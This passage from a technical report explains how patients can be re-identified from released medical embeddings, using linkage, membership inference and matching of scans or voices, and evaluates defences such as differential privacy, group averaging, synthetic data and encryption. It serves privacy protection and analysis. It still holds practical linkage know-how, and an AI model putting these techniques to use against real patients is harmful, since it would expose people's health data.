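Other kinds of data show a similar decline. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues searched five times as many reports, the precision of their 100 most confident X-ray links fell by almost half. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes a test in which accuracy declined as researchers added between 1,000 and 10,000 other people to a collection of 202. By comparison, India's national identity system holds records of more than 1.4 billion people.

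### Forecasting from a small test

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a way to estimate accuracy in a collection too large to test. They begin with exact matching on facts such as postal code and birth date. If four people share the same facts, a guess among them is right 25% of the time. Each group of people who share the same facts therefore yields one correct match on average, whatever its size, and the share of people correctly matched is

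$$\kappa(n)=\frac{\text{expected number of different groups among } n \text{ people}}{n}$$

Their model describes the groups with two numbers. Entropy is the average information, in bits, that the facts provide. What they call tail complexity is high when many people belong to very rare groups. Accuracy then falls slowly as the population grows, because people with rare combinations of facts tend to remain unique. Entropy alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. With 40 bits, the model gives an accuracy of 99% among the world's population for one moderate value of tail complexity and 45% for a high one.

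Suppose a method identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000. Extending a straight line through these results, plotted against the logarithm of the number of people, would give 61% among 10,000, but the scaling law predicts 21%. A simpler calculation shows why the drop can be so steep. It assumes that people fall at random into 2,150 equally common groups, and gives 98% for 100 people, 80% for 1,000 and 21% for 10,000. When groups greatly outnumber people, most people have a group to themselves, but once every group is occupied, additional people add no correct matches.

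Embeddings don't sort people into exact groups, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them. Rocher and colleagues tested the law on them anyway, using published results for methods that learn to match faces, movements, contacts and writing. The typical error was 10 percentage points for a collection ten times larger than the one measured, 18 points for one a hundred times larger and 23 points for one a thousand times larger, where picking a number at random gave an error of 29 points. The paper's headline error of 5.1 points is for exact matching. Results from 150 people might therefore support a rough forecast for 1,500, but are unlikely to support one for a city of a million.

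The researchers use the law to forecast that a version of FaceNet could pick out 62% of the world's population from one photograph each. Their measurements covered up to a million faces, so the forecast is for a collection about 7,500 times larger than any they tested. They also forecast that a method based on writing style, tested on 500 authors, would lose accuracy quickly among more than 100 to 1,000 people. That forecast applies only to that method, and the language-model attack by Lermen and colleagues still found more than half of its targets among 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

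### Closed and open collections

Rank-1 accuracy assumes a closed collection, where the person being searched for is always present. An open collection, where the person may be absent, requires two error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for absent people that return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the collection that fail to return them. A closed test can't measure the false positive identification rate, because every search is for someone in the collection.

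The right minimum score for accepting a match depends on the data. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set this minimum using good photographs and then applied it to badly degraded ones. The system accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the collection, while still rejecting nearly everyone who was absent.

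They propose accepting a match only if ten separately trained face encoders all rank the same person first. This works because a person's true match tends to rank first with every encoder, whereas the top-ranked lookalike tends to vary between encoders. With good photographs, the rule accepted almost everyone who was in the collection and rejected 92% to 94% of those who were not. With photographs reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, it accepted only 28% to 46% of those present, but at least 97% of those accepted were matched to the right person. An attacker could use this rule on released scans or photographs. The clinic can't apply it directly to the hospital's embeddings, because they all came from one encoder.

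The number of candidates also depends on what the attacker wants to find out. If the clinic wants Ruth's row, it searches the hospital's 10,000 rows, however many people live in the city. If it knows she had a scan there, the collection is also closed.

### A limit on the best possible attacker

All these rates belong to particular attacks, and a better attack might identify more people. Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, a study led by researchers at Google, calculate the accuracy of the best possible attacker. Their starting point is a matrix *P* with a row for each of *n* users and a column for each of *m* possible representations. The entry *P*[*i*, *o*] is the probability that user *i* receives representation *o*. The attacker knows the matrix, sees the representation of one user chosen at random and has to name that user. The best strategy is to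 name whoever is most likely to receive that representation, which gives an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{o}\max_i P[i,o]$$

In words, the attacker's accuracy is the sum of the largest entries in each column, divided by the number of users. Suppose there are three users and two representations:

| User | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 |
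| Largest entry | 1 | 1 |

The largest entries add up to 2, so the best attacker is right 2/3 of the time. This attacker guesses Ben when they see A and Chloe when they see B.

No entry can exceed 1, so the accuracy can't exceed *m*/*n*. Carey and colleagues applied their framework to Topics, a system proposed for Google's Chrome browser that would give websites one of a user's main interests from a list of about 350. A website that sees one topic from one of a million users can correctly identify that user at most 0.035% of the time (350/1,000,000). One topic carries at most log₂ 350, or about 8.5, bits, so the limit based on bits, (1 + bits)/log₂ *n*, is much looser and would allow an accuracy of up to 47%.

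The *m*/*n* limit soon becomes useless as representations get longer. Four topics seen one after another can form 350⁴ (about 15 billion) sequences. Among a million users, *m*/*n* is then 15,000, which rules out nothing because accuracy can't exceed 1. Even the sixteen-number embedding described earlier, which carries 48 bits, has about 280 trillion possible values. The limit therefore doesn't show whether embeddings are easy to link. A useful estimate would need the full matrix, including how often new scans of each patient would produce each possible vector. Carey and colleagues assume a finite list of representations and leave continuous ones to later work.

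The paper also considers an attacker who doesn't know the matrix but has one earlier representation of every user, which is closer to the clinic's position. The same formula then applies to the attacker's best estimate of the matrix.

An attacker who sees everyone's representations can do better than one who sees only one. In an example from the paper, each of two users receives a personal mark half the time and a shared mark otherwise. An attacker who sees one user's mark identifies that user correctly 3/4 of the time. Seeing both marks raises this to 7/8, because a single personal mark identifies both users by elimination. The hospital's release contains every row, so it gives the clinic this advantage.

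### Average and individual risk

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the attacker always identifies Ben and Chloe and never identifies Ana, so the average of 2/3 doesn't describe any of them.

Moritz Knolle and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real medical data, which they describe in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. Their attack is membership inference, not linkage. For each of seven datasets they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They could then compare, for every record, the confidence of the models that had trained on it with the confidence of those that had not:

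$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the average confidence in each group of models, on a transformed scale, *σ* is its standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability under a bell curve. The AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. At 0.5 the attacker can only guess, and at 1 the attacker can always tell whether a model was trained on the record. If the averages differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is 0.92. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records.

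The attack performed poorly on average but was almost perfect for a few patients in each of the seven datasets. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

Larger models exposed more patients. In a collection of skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. The share of patients who did rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger model, 1 in 1,000 with an even larger one, and 1 in 10 in the last test. The researchers attribute the trend to model size, but the last two tests used the same type of network and increased the images from 64 to 128 pixels per side, so the extra detail probably contributed too.

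Patients from small groups were often among the most exposed. In a collection of mammograms, findings suggesting cancer were nearly thirteen times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole collection. In emergency-department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common in the most exposed 1% as overall.

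An attacker might not need the exact record used in training. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training a model on a patient's old records also changes its predictions for that patient's later records, even if the patient's health has changed. The paper is mainly concerned that this could lead to wrong diagnoses, but it suggests that somebody with only Ruth's newer scan might learn that an older one was used to train a model.

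These results don't carry over directly to linkage, which doesn't depend on what a model has memorised. But linkage risk was also uneven in the X-ray study, and Rocher and colleagues warn that some people are identifiable even when average accuracy is 5%. Nobody has yet established whether patients from small groups are also the easiest to link.

### How likely is re-identification in practice?

Some neuroimaging researchers think small tests have greatly exaggerated the risk of re-identification. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) examines a study by Schwarz and colleagues that used face recognition to match brain scans of 157 people to photographs of them. Hospitals often "deface" scans, or remove the face, before sharing them. After one common defacing program was used, the software still matched 10% of the scans, or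 38% if the attacker filled in the missing parts with an average face.

Jwa and colleagues simulated what would happen with more candidates. They gave each artificial person 1,000 random features and added enough noise to reproduce the two match rates among 157 people. They then enlarged the group to the number of people in the Pittsburgh area who might have taken part in a study there.

| What the attacker knows | Candidates | Face removed | Average face filled in |
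|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| Age 25–29, female, Black | 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Age 25–29, female | 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Age 20–49, female | 423,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Age 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The table shows that a success rate measured on 157 people can't be applied to a city. It also shows how much ordinary facts such as age help an attacker. Shared datasets usually give a participant's exact age, but the researchers only had population figures for five-year bands. Exact age would cut 6,500 candidates to about 1,300. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a success rate of roughly 16% for 1,300 candidates when an average face has been filled in.

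The simulation probably understates the risk to some participants because it gives everyone the same amount of noise. In the original study, the program left part of the face visible in 13% of scans, and the software was highly accurate on scans like these. The overall 10% match rate may therefore reflect a high risk for a few people and almost none for the rest. For those few, accuracy would fall much more slowly as the number of candidates grew.

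The figure of 865,000 also assumes an attacker who has everyone's photograph and doesn't know who took part. Somebody who knows that a colleague took part only has to compare the colleague's photograph with the scans in the study. The simulation doesn't cover matching one brain scan to another, which can be done without a face. Sharma and colleagues linked scans across datasets after removing the whole skull.

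A broader assessment, *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, November 2026), rates 34 types of brain data. The experts first listed the types they knew of and rated each from 1 to 5. Some had rated the chance of putting a name to the data, while others had rated how distinctive the data were, so they rated the two separately in a second survey. Groups of four to seven experts then discussed the results, starting with the undecided cases, and revised some ratings.

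The study classified only one of the 34 data types as identifiable, namely unaltered structural MRI and CT scans, which show the face. It classified 20 as distinctive, meaning that the data can be used to tell people apart but pose no obvious risk of revealing a name, and 13 as unlikely to distinguish people or reveal a name. It concluded that 38% to 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions. The lower figure counts only the 13 types in the last group, and the upper figure adds ten borderline types from the distinctive group.

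The conclusion applies only to brains without visible abnormalities and to imaging data alone, after identifying details have been removed from the files. It also assumes that there are no large public collections of named brain scans and that suitable safeguards are in place wherever the data are used. The percentages are shares of data types, not of patients or datasets, and the experts say that a low rating doesn't mean zero risk. The consensus isn't fully independent of the Pittsburgh simulation, because Jwa co-wrote both. The data types it lists don't include embeddings from learned encoders.

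The experts gave one of the ten borderline types, a table of anatomical measurements, the lowest possible rating for re-identification. Yet fifteen such measurements linked most of the scans in both OASIS-2 and MIRIAD. These findings are compatible because the experts were judging how likely it was that anyone could attach a name, and they considered named reference scans hard to obtain. They acknowledge that researchers have matched people using hospital records, but consider this route unlikely because hospitals control and monitor access. Their judgement is reasonable for an outsider but not for the clinic.

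## Changing features so that they no longer match

The hospital can't control which scans the clinic holds, but it can blur the embeddings it releases, replace them with invented ones or choose an encoder that keeps less of what makes a brain recognisable. Each change is meant to stop particular attacks and does nothing against others.

| Defence | What it changes | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
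| Noise on each embedding | The released vector | Linkage, attribute inference and inversion |
| Private training | The encoder | Membership inference |
| Averaging over groups | The released vector | Linkage to a single row |
| Synthetic embeddings | The rows, which become invented ones | Linkage |
| Identity removal | What the encoder keeps | Linkage |
| Biased local data | The training data on each device | Recognising who sent an update |
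| Disguised recordings or reports | The record itself | Matching by voice or wording |
| Protected templates | The stored vector | Inversion and linkage across databases |
| Encrypted comparison | Who can read the vector | Theft, or a curious server |

Secure aggregation is not in the table because it hides individual updates without changing their sum. A fair test of a defence assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of it, since attackers adapt and methods rarely stay secret. Few studies test defences this way.

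### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a released result can depend on one person's data. If the hospital adds random noise to each embedding before releasing it, the limit can apply to every row separately. For any two records *x* and *x′*, and any set *E* of possible outputs, the noisy procedure *A* must satisfy

$$P[A(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(x')\in E]+\delta$$

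Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever had a seizure, and each person tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has had a seizure as from someone who hasn't. Since *e*^1.1 is about 3, the survey has an epsilon of about 1.1. The other number, delta, is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit. When delta is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

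A pure guarantee caps re-identification. Carey and colleagues derive the cap from their formula for the best possible attacker, whose accuracy is the sum of the largest entries in each column of their matrix, divided by the number of users *n*. Under pure differential privacy, no entry can exceed *e*^ε times Ana's entry in the same column. Ana's entries add up to 1, so the largest entries add up to at most *e*^ε, and

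$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{n}$$

If the hospital's 10,000 rows belong to 10,000 patients, the cap is 0.03% when epsilon is 1, 0.5% when it is 4 and 30% when it is 8. Above about 9.2, the cap is 100% and no longer limits the attack. A real attack may fall far below these caps. Still, a hospital's promise of differential privacy means very little if it doesn't state epsilon.

The clinic's task is slightly different, because it starts with Ruth and looks for her row among all the others. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) prove the same cap for this case in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*. The cap holds even though their attacker sees every noisy row, in shuffled order, and knows exactly how likely each person's data are to produce each possible row, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

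The cap depends on what else the attacker knows, because *n* counts only the candidates that remain. The hospital publishes the year of each scan without noise. If the year and other facts leave the clinic with 100 possible rows for Ruth, the cap at an epsilon of 1 rises from 0.03% to 2.7%. Epsilon also adds up across releases. If the hospital releases three noisy embeddings of Ruth, each with an epsilon of 1, and marks them as coming from one patient, their combined epsilon is 3.

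A system can also be safe without differential privacy. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ben always receives representation A and Chloe never does, so no finite epsilon can bound the difference between them. Carey and colleagues extend this example to *n* users whose chance of receiving A falls in equal steps from 1 to 0. The best attacker guesses correctly only twice in *n* tries on average, or 0.02% of the time with 10,000 users.

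### How much noise an embedding needs

Many encoders scale every embedding to a length of 1. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so 2 is the largest difference, Δ, that the noise has to hide. Nguyen (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Data Privacy in Distributed Environments with Non-Parametric Federated Learning*, uses the standard formula for the spread of bell-curve noise:

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

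With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, this gives 2 × 4.84/0.5, or about 19.4. Noise of that size is added to each number in the embedding. If the embedding has 512 numbers, their typical size is only 1/√512, or about 0.044. The noise vector's length is then about 19.4 × √512, roughly 440 times the length of the embedding.

Averaging many noisy rows helps little. In an average of 5,000 rows, the noise shrinks by a factor of √5,000, or 71, but is still six times as long as an embedding. A researcher would need rows from about 19 million patients to reduce the noise to a tenth of an embedding's length.

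The hospital would do much better to average the embeddings first and add noise once. One patient can shift the average of 10,000 embeddings by at most 2/10,000, so noise with a total length of 0.044 gives the same epsilon and delta. This makes it practical to publish private averages over large groups, though not a useful private row for each patient.

So much noise is necessary because most of it points in directions that don't hide anyone. Suppose the noise on each number is only 0.5, which makes the noise vector 11 times as long as the embedding. An attacker knows the exact embeddings of two patients, which are at right angles to each other, and has to decide which patient a noisy row came from. Only the noise along the line between the two embeddings affects that decision, so the attacker is still right 92% of the time.

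A weaker promise needs less noise, though still a great deal. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) includes a proof that bell-curve noise limits an attacker who must pick one of *m* equally likely candidates:

$$\text{accuracy}\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac1m\right)+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under a bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. With 10,000 candidates and the noise calculated above, the limit is 0.015%, barely more than the 0.01% for guessing. If the hospital would accept a limit of 1%, the noise on each number could fall from 19 to 1.4. The noise vector as a whole would still be 32 times as long as the embedding.

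The hospital might be able to add less noise, because Δ in the same formula only has to cover the candidates that the hospital wants to make hard to tell apart. If their embeddings all lie within 0.2 of each other, a tenth of the noise is enough, but patients with more unusual brains would get weaker protection.

Kaushik and colleagues added noise to embeddings of celebrities' faces from ArcFace, a face-recognition encoder. The share of embeddings matched to the right person among 80 people fell from 99.4% to 1.3%, which is what guessing gives. The noise also destroyed other information, since accuracy in predicting sex fell from 98.1% to 49.5%.

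They recommend an epsilon of 0.1 or less, but their method guarantees less privacy than an epsilon of 0.1 should. They add Laplace noise, which must be scaled to the largest possible sum of the absolute differences between two vectors. For vectors of 512 numbers, that sum can reach 2√512, or about 45, but they used 2, the limit on the straight-line distance. An epsilon they call 0.1 could therefore be as high as 2.3.

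### Private training protects other people

Noise can instead be added while training the encoder. Each training step limits how much any one record can change the encoder and adds noise to the combined change, so the finished encoder depends very little on any single record. This guarantee can cover one image (example-level privacy) or everything one person contributed (user-level privacy), which is much stronger when people contribute many images.

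Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, trained encoders in this way on faces, landmarks and natural species. Training a face encoder normally uses a final layer with separate parameters for each person. With a million people and embeddings of 128 numbers, this layer has 128 million parameters, and adding noise to all of them would obscure the training signal. The researchers instead trained a small temporary version of the layer for each group of people and never shared it, so only the rest of the encoder needed noise. They estimate that with millions of participants, epsilon could stay below 4 while usefulness fell by no more than 5%, though their own datasets each had fewer than 100,000 users.

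The guarantee covers only the people whose photographs trained the encoder, not those whose photographs go through it later. With a loss of only 5%, a face encoder can still tell strangers apart nearly as well as before. Ruth gains nothing from private training either, because the hospital used a public encoder that was not trained on her scans.

The X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues shows how little private training can do against linkage. They repeated their attack, filtering by sex, age band and projection, on versions of BioViL-T that they had trained further. These are the shares of correct matches among the 100 most confident:

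| Version of the model | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | ReXGradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 22.2% | 2.0% | 24.1% |
| Further training with differential privacy | 46.7% | 13.8% | 42.2% |
| Further training without it | 62.9% | 24.5% | 52.2% |

Linkage rose even with differential privacy, because the extra training taught the model to match X-rays with their reports, including those of patients outside the training data. The private version linked fewer reports than the one trained without noise, but this may be because the researchers kept the private version that linked least in a preliminary test and the ordinary version that linked most. Differential privacy hardly affected usefulness. On a test of recognising findings without further training, the private version scored 69.9%, compared with 68.9% for the published model.

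The guarantee was also weak for patients with many X-rays. Epsilon was 1.99 for a single training image, but one patient could have up to 124 images. The standard way of extending the guarantee to all of them gives an epsilon of about 247, which is too large to provide any meaningful protection.

Private training can weaken the attacks it is designed for, but it can also make the model less useful. Li and colleagues tested whether a server can tell which sites trained on a person's data, and tried user-level privacy as a defence. With an epsilon of 22, the attack's accuracy fell by 36%, but the model lost 20% of its usefulness. The formal guarantee is practically empty at that setting, since *e*²² is about 3.6 billion, so the experiment is the only evidence of protection. Most of the settings they tried did not prevent the attack.

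### Averaging over groups of patients

A hospital can adapt Sweeney's k-anonymity to embeddings by sorting them into groups of at least *k* similar ones and replacing each embedding with its group's average. Every row is then identical to at least *k* − 1 others. Carey and colleagues prove that an attacker can't name the right owner of a row more than one time in *k*, however much the attacker knows about the method. With groups of ten, the limit is 10%.

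The proof assumes that the *k* rows belong to *k* different people. Repeated scans of Ruth resemble each other, so a program that groups similar embeddings will tend to put them together, and a group of five could consist entirely of her scans. The hospital would have to ensure that each group contains at least *k* different patients. The usual grouping method, k-means, doesn't do this because it fixes the number of groups but not their sizes, so a patient with a very unusual brain could end up alone in a group.

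Averaging still has the weakness that Sweeney had already found in tables. In Nguyen's version, each group gets the most common label among its members, so the clinic can find the group average nearest to its own scan of Ruth and read her likely diagnosis from the group's label.

Nguyen also adds noise to each average. One patient can shift the average of *k* embeddings by at most 2/*k*, so larger groups need proportionally less noise. For the vector of 512 numbers, groups of ten would reduce the noise from 440 times the embedding's length to 44 times. The groups would have to be about 440 strong for the noise to be as short as the embedding. In Nguyen's tests, the noisy averages became much less like the real data once epsilon fell below 1.

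The formula treats the groups as fixed, but changing one patient's embedding can move other patients into different groups. Unless the grouping step is also differentially private, the stated epsilon doesn't cover the whole procedure.

### Synthetic embeddings

The hospital can train a generator, a model that produces new embeddings resembling the real ones, and release only the new embeddings instead of blurring its rows. No released row then belongs to a patient, so the clinic has nothing to link Ruth's scan to. The generator may still have memorised some patients and reproduce embeddings very close to theirs. Training it with differential privacy limits this risk.

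Nguyen tested both approaches by simulating several sites that share altered embeddings and each keep their own real ones. The table compares the two approaches with an existing method in which sites share only one average per category, without noise.

| What the sites share | Accuracy, organs in CT scans | Accuracy, cancer in tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| One average per category, no noise | 76.9% | 94.1% |
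| Noisy group averages | 76.4% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic embeddings | 77.0% | 94.6% |

These apparently small losses come from a lenient test. Each prediction combined a model trained on the site's own data with one trained on the shared data, and the site's own model typically got about 70% of the weight. The figures don't show how well a researcher with no scans of their own would do using only the shared data.

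The synthetic embeddings stayed close to the real data even when epsilon was 0.01, which is hard to explain. Some sites had fewer than 500 training images, and at that setting, replacing a hundred of them should change the probability of any outcome by a factor of less than three. The generator should therefore have learned very little from those sites. Somebody should check the result before a hospital relies on it.

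Nguyen measured privacy with four general tests. Two compared distances between released and real embeddings, and two tried membership inference, which did no better than guessing. None used a second scan of the same patient, as the clinic would, or an attacker who had adapted to the defence. The results are encouraging about protection against membership inference, but the tests did not measure linkage.

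### Training that removes identity

A hospital that trains its own encoder can try to keep identity out of the embeddings from the start. One method trains a second network, the adversary, to recognise patients from the embeddings, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail:

$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;\bigl(L_{\text{diagnosis}}-\lambda L_{\text{identity}}\bigr)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the diagnosis, and the second is the adversary's error in recognising the patient. A larger *λ* makes the encoder lose more diagnostic accuracy in order to hide identity. Another method, disentangling, trains the encoder to put identity and medical information in separate parts of the vector so that the hospital can delete the identity part.

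Most of the evidence comes from face recognition, where the methods have the opposite aim of hiding sex, age or ethnicity while keeping identity. Kaushik and colleagues review several of these methods and conclude that none reduces leakage of these attributes to the level of guessing. They also cite attacks that recovered attributes the methods were supposed to have removed.

An encoder trained against an adversary learns to defeat that one network, which is a poor test of whether it can resist a real attacker. An attacker can train a different network on the finished embeddings, using pairs of scans known to come from the same person. A hospital that wants to know whether its embeddings still reveal identity should run this attack itself.

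Changing the features makes them less useful for diagnosis the more the information that identifies a person overlaps with the information that reveals their condition, so the loss would probably be greater for brain scans than for the EEG recordings that Lin and colleagues studied.

Shortening an embedding is not enough to stop it from matching. When Kaushik and colleagues compressed ArcFace's embeddings to 64 numbers, the share of celebrities recognised fell only from 99.4% to 97.9%.

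### Biased local data

Orekondy and colleagues, who recognised the senders of model updates by their habits, also tested a defence in which users add public pictures of one randomly chosen topic to their training data. For example, if Alice mostly photographs cars and adds pictures of sport, her updates then reflect an interest she doesn't have.

The researchers sorted a large public collection into 100 to 500 topics, and each device picked one. When the added data was half the size of the person's own, the attack's average precision on the OpenImages photographs fell by 75%, compared with only 45% when the added pictures were random. The largest reduction in their tests was 95%, with almost no loss in the trained model's accuracy. On the two photograph collections, accuracy sometimes improved because the model had more examples to learn from. However, the devices need labelled public data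 and have to train for longer.

Adding noise to the updates worked much worse. It damaged the model badly before it protected anyone, probably because the tests included only 53 to 327 people. Private training of this kind usually relies on thousands of participants to average out the noise.

The 95% figure applies to an attacker who hasn't adapted to the added pictures. The researchers gave the server a lot of data about each person, but they don't describe a server that allows for those pictures. Such a server could combine each person's known photographs with each of the public topics, compute the resulting updates and train its attack on them. With 53 people and 100 topics, there would be only 5,300 combinations.

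The added topic could even help an attacker link Alice's updates to each other. If she keeps the same false interest in sport throughout training, it becomes another stable feature of her updates. An attacker who links updates across successive rounds, like the one in *Fingerprint Attack*, might use it to collect all of her updates.

### Disguised voices and rewritten reports

A data holder can also disguise the record before anyone encodes it. Voice anonymisation software changes how a speaker sounds but keeps the words, and sometimes the emotion. Researchers usually test it by checking whether a speaker-recognition system can still match the disguised voice to the original.

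*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) tested a different kind of match, in which the attacker uses classifiers to estimate a speaker's sex, age group, accent and type of profession from one disguised recording. The attacker then looks for known speakers with the same four values and picks one at random if there are several. The test used recordings of 72 celebrities and four anonymisation systems.

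If the software had made all the speakers look alike, the attacker would have been wrong 98.6% of the time. The reported error rates were only 58% to 82%, compared with 67% to 72% for undisguised speech. But two of the lowest rates can't be right as the paper defines them. A recording matches its speaker's true profile only if all four of the attacker's estimates are correct. With one system, STTTS, the classifiers got the profession right for only 26% of recordings, yet the attack supposedly named 38% of speakers. With another, ASRBN, they got the age group right for 36% of recordings, yet the attack supposedly named 42% of speakers. The researchers may have left out speakers for whom the attacker found no match.

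The results are more plausible when the attacker compares the recordings with profiles that the same classifiers estimated from the speakers' ordinary speech. The attacker then identified 18% to 29% of speakers, compared with 1.4% by guessing. This can work even when the estimates are wrong, because a classifier that makes the same mistake about a speaker twice still produces a match.

The attacker in this study had no access to the anonymisation software. An attacker with access could train the classifiers on disguised speech and would probably do better. The study didn't measure how much less useful the disguise made the recordings. It also involved only 72 people, and in a larger group many more speakers would share each combination of attributes.

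Rewriting text has a similar weakness. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried six ways of altering radiology reports while keeping them as prose, including having a language model rewrite them. Before any changes, 28.7% of the attack's 1,000 most confident matches paired an X-ray with the right report. Afterwards, between 23.2% and 36.4% did, so changing the wording gave no dependable protection. The clinical findings link a report to its X-ray, and the rewritten versions still contained them.

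A seventh version replaced each report with a standard list of up to 14 findings, and precision fell to 2.0%. But the lists no longer contained any detectable mention of which side a finding was on, how severe it was or how it compared with an earlier scan, so they would not suit research that needs those details.

### Protected templates

Banks and border agencies that use face recognition have long had to protect stored embeddings, which they call templates. People cannot replace their faces as they would a leaked password, so a protected template should be hard to invert, unlinkable to the same person's templates in other databases, and replaceable if stolen.

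PolyProtect, one of the methods that Kaushik and colleagues tested, gives each user a secret set of coefficients and exponents. It takes a few numbers from the embedding at a time and combines them into one. Suppose two of the numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, the coefficients are 3 and −4, and the exponents are 2 and 1. The stored template contains 3 × 0.2² − 4 × 0.5¹ = −1.88. Many other pairs of numbers would give the same result, which makes inversion harder. If the template leaks, the operator can issue a new one with different coefficients.

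PolyProtect barely reduced recognition, which was still 99.4% on the celebrity photographs, but it also concealed very little. Classifiers still predicted sex correctly for 97% of the protected templates in one of the paper's tables and 86% in another.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the method and each user's coefficients. That is a suitably demanding test of whether templates can be inverted, but templates can't be unlinkable under this assumption, because anyone with a user's coefficients and another picture of that user can compute the same kind of template and compare the two.

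Template protection also suits a phone better than a research file. The phone only has to check whether one known user is present, so each user can have different coefficients. If the hospital gave each patient a different secret transformation, the rows would no longer be comparable, and nobody could train a diagnostic model on them. It could use one secret transformation for the whole file, but then anyone who learned the secret could undo the protection for every patient.

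A random rotation, one such shared transformation, changes every number in an embedding but keeps all the distances between embeddings, so most models can still learn from them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues rotated BioViL-T's X-ray and report embeddings independently. Among the 100 most confident matches, precision fell from 22.2% to zero on MIMIC-CXR and from 24.1% to 7.9% on ReXGradient. A classifier that used only the images worked as well as before, with a score of 78.8%. But the model could no longer connect images with words, and its ability to recognise findings from a written description fell to chance.

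The rotation stops an attacker only while it stays secret and the attacker has nothing but the rotated embeddings. With about 512 pairs of original and rotated embeddings, the clinic could calculate a rotation of 512-number embeddings exactly. It would need more pairs if it had only later scans of the same patients. In the X-ray study, the attacker also had the images, so it could ignore the rotation, train new layers on public X-rays and reports, and match 81.9% of the top 100 in MIMIC-CXR.

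### Comparing encrypted embeddings

Ordinary encryption protects an embedding in storage, but somebody has to decrypt it before using it. With fully homomorphic encryption, a server can compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings without decrypting them, by multiplying and adding the encrypted numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it.

Kaushik and colleagues combined this with compression to 64 numbers and PolyProtect. The system still recognised 97.0% of the celebrities. A classifier trained on the encrypted data predicted sex correctly 52.2% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the same answer. The attacker in this test knew the whole method and the public encryption key, but not the secret key.

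The main drawback is slowness. Comparing two embeddings of 512 numbers took 9.5 seconds, and comparing two of 64 numbers took 1.1 seconds. A phone user might tolerate that wait, but the clinic's 20 million comparisons would take about 250 days with the shorter embeddings and six years with the longer ones, if a machine like the researchers' ran them one after another. Processing many pairs at once could shorten this considerably.

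Encryption controls who can read the embeddings and the results, but it doesn't make two scans of Ruth less alike. If the hospital and the clinic searched for shared patients in encrypted form, the server would learn nothing, but whoever held the key would learn which row was hers. And if the hospital gave researchers the key to train models on the embeddings, any of them with another scan of Ruth could link it to her row as easily as without encryption.

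## When the law treats a feature vector as anonymous

If the hospital's file is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining de-identification* that nobody then needs a legal basis to use the data, there is no limit on how long the data can be kept, and patients cannot demand to see their rows or have them deleted. If the file is personal data, the GDPR's requirements on all three points apply, along with stricter rules for health data because the rows contain diagnoses.

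Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the whole file is personal data if some patients in it remain identifiable, unless the hospital handles their rows separately. Anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so it also needs a legal basis. An anonymous file becomes personal data again if new data or techniques make identification likely, and whoever controls it is then responsible for what they do with it.

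### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR protects information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A row with Ruth's diagnosis clearly relates to somebody, so the GDPR protects it if she is identifiable. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, she is identifiable if the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use means that would identify her, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

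The EU's Court of Justice disregards a means of identification if the chance that it will identify someone is insignificant in reality, which may be because it is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The EDPB's draft limits how far a data holder can rely on these exceptions. Most known techniques run on ordinary computers, so computing costs will rarely rule one out, though the cost of collecting auxiliary data might. A company that lacks the skill to identify people can hire someone who has it. A legal ban counts only if it really restrains the people concerned, and a contractual ban does not qualify.

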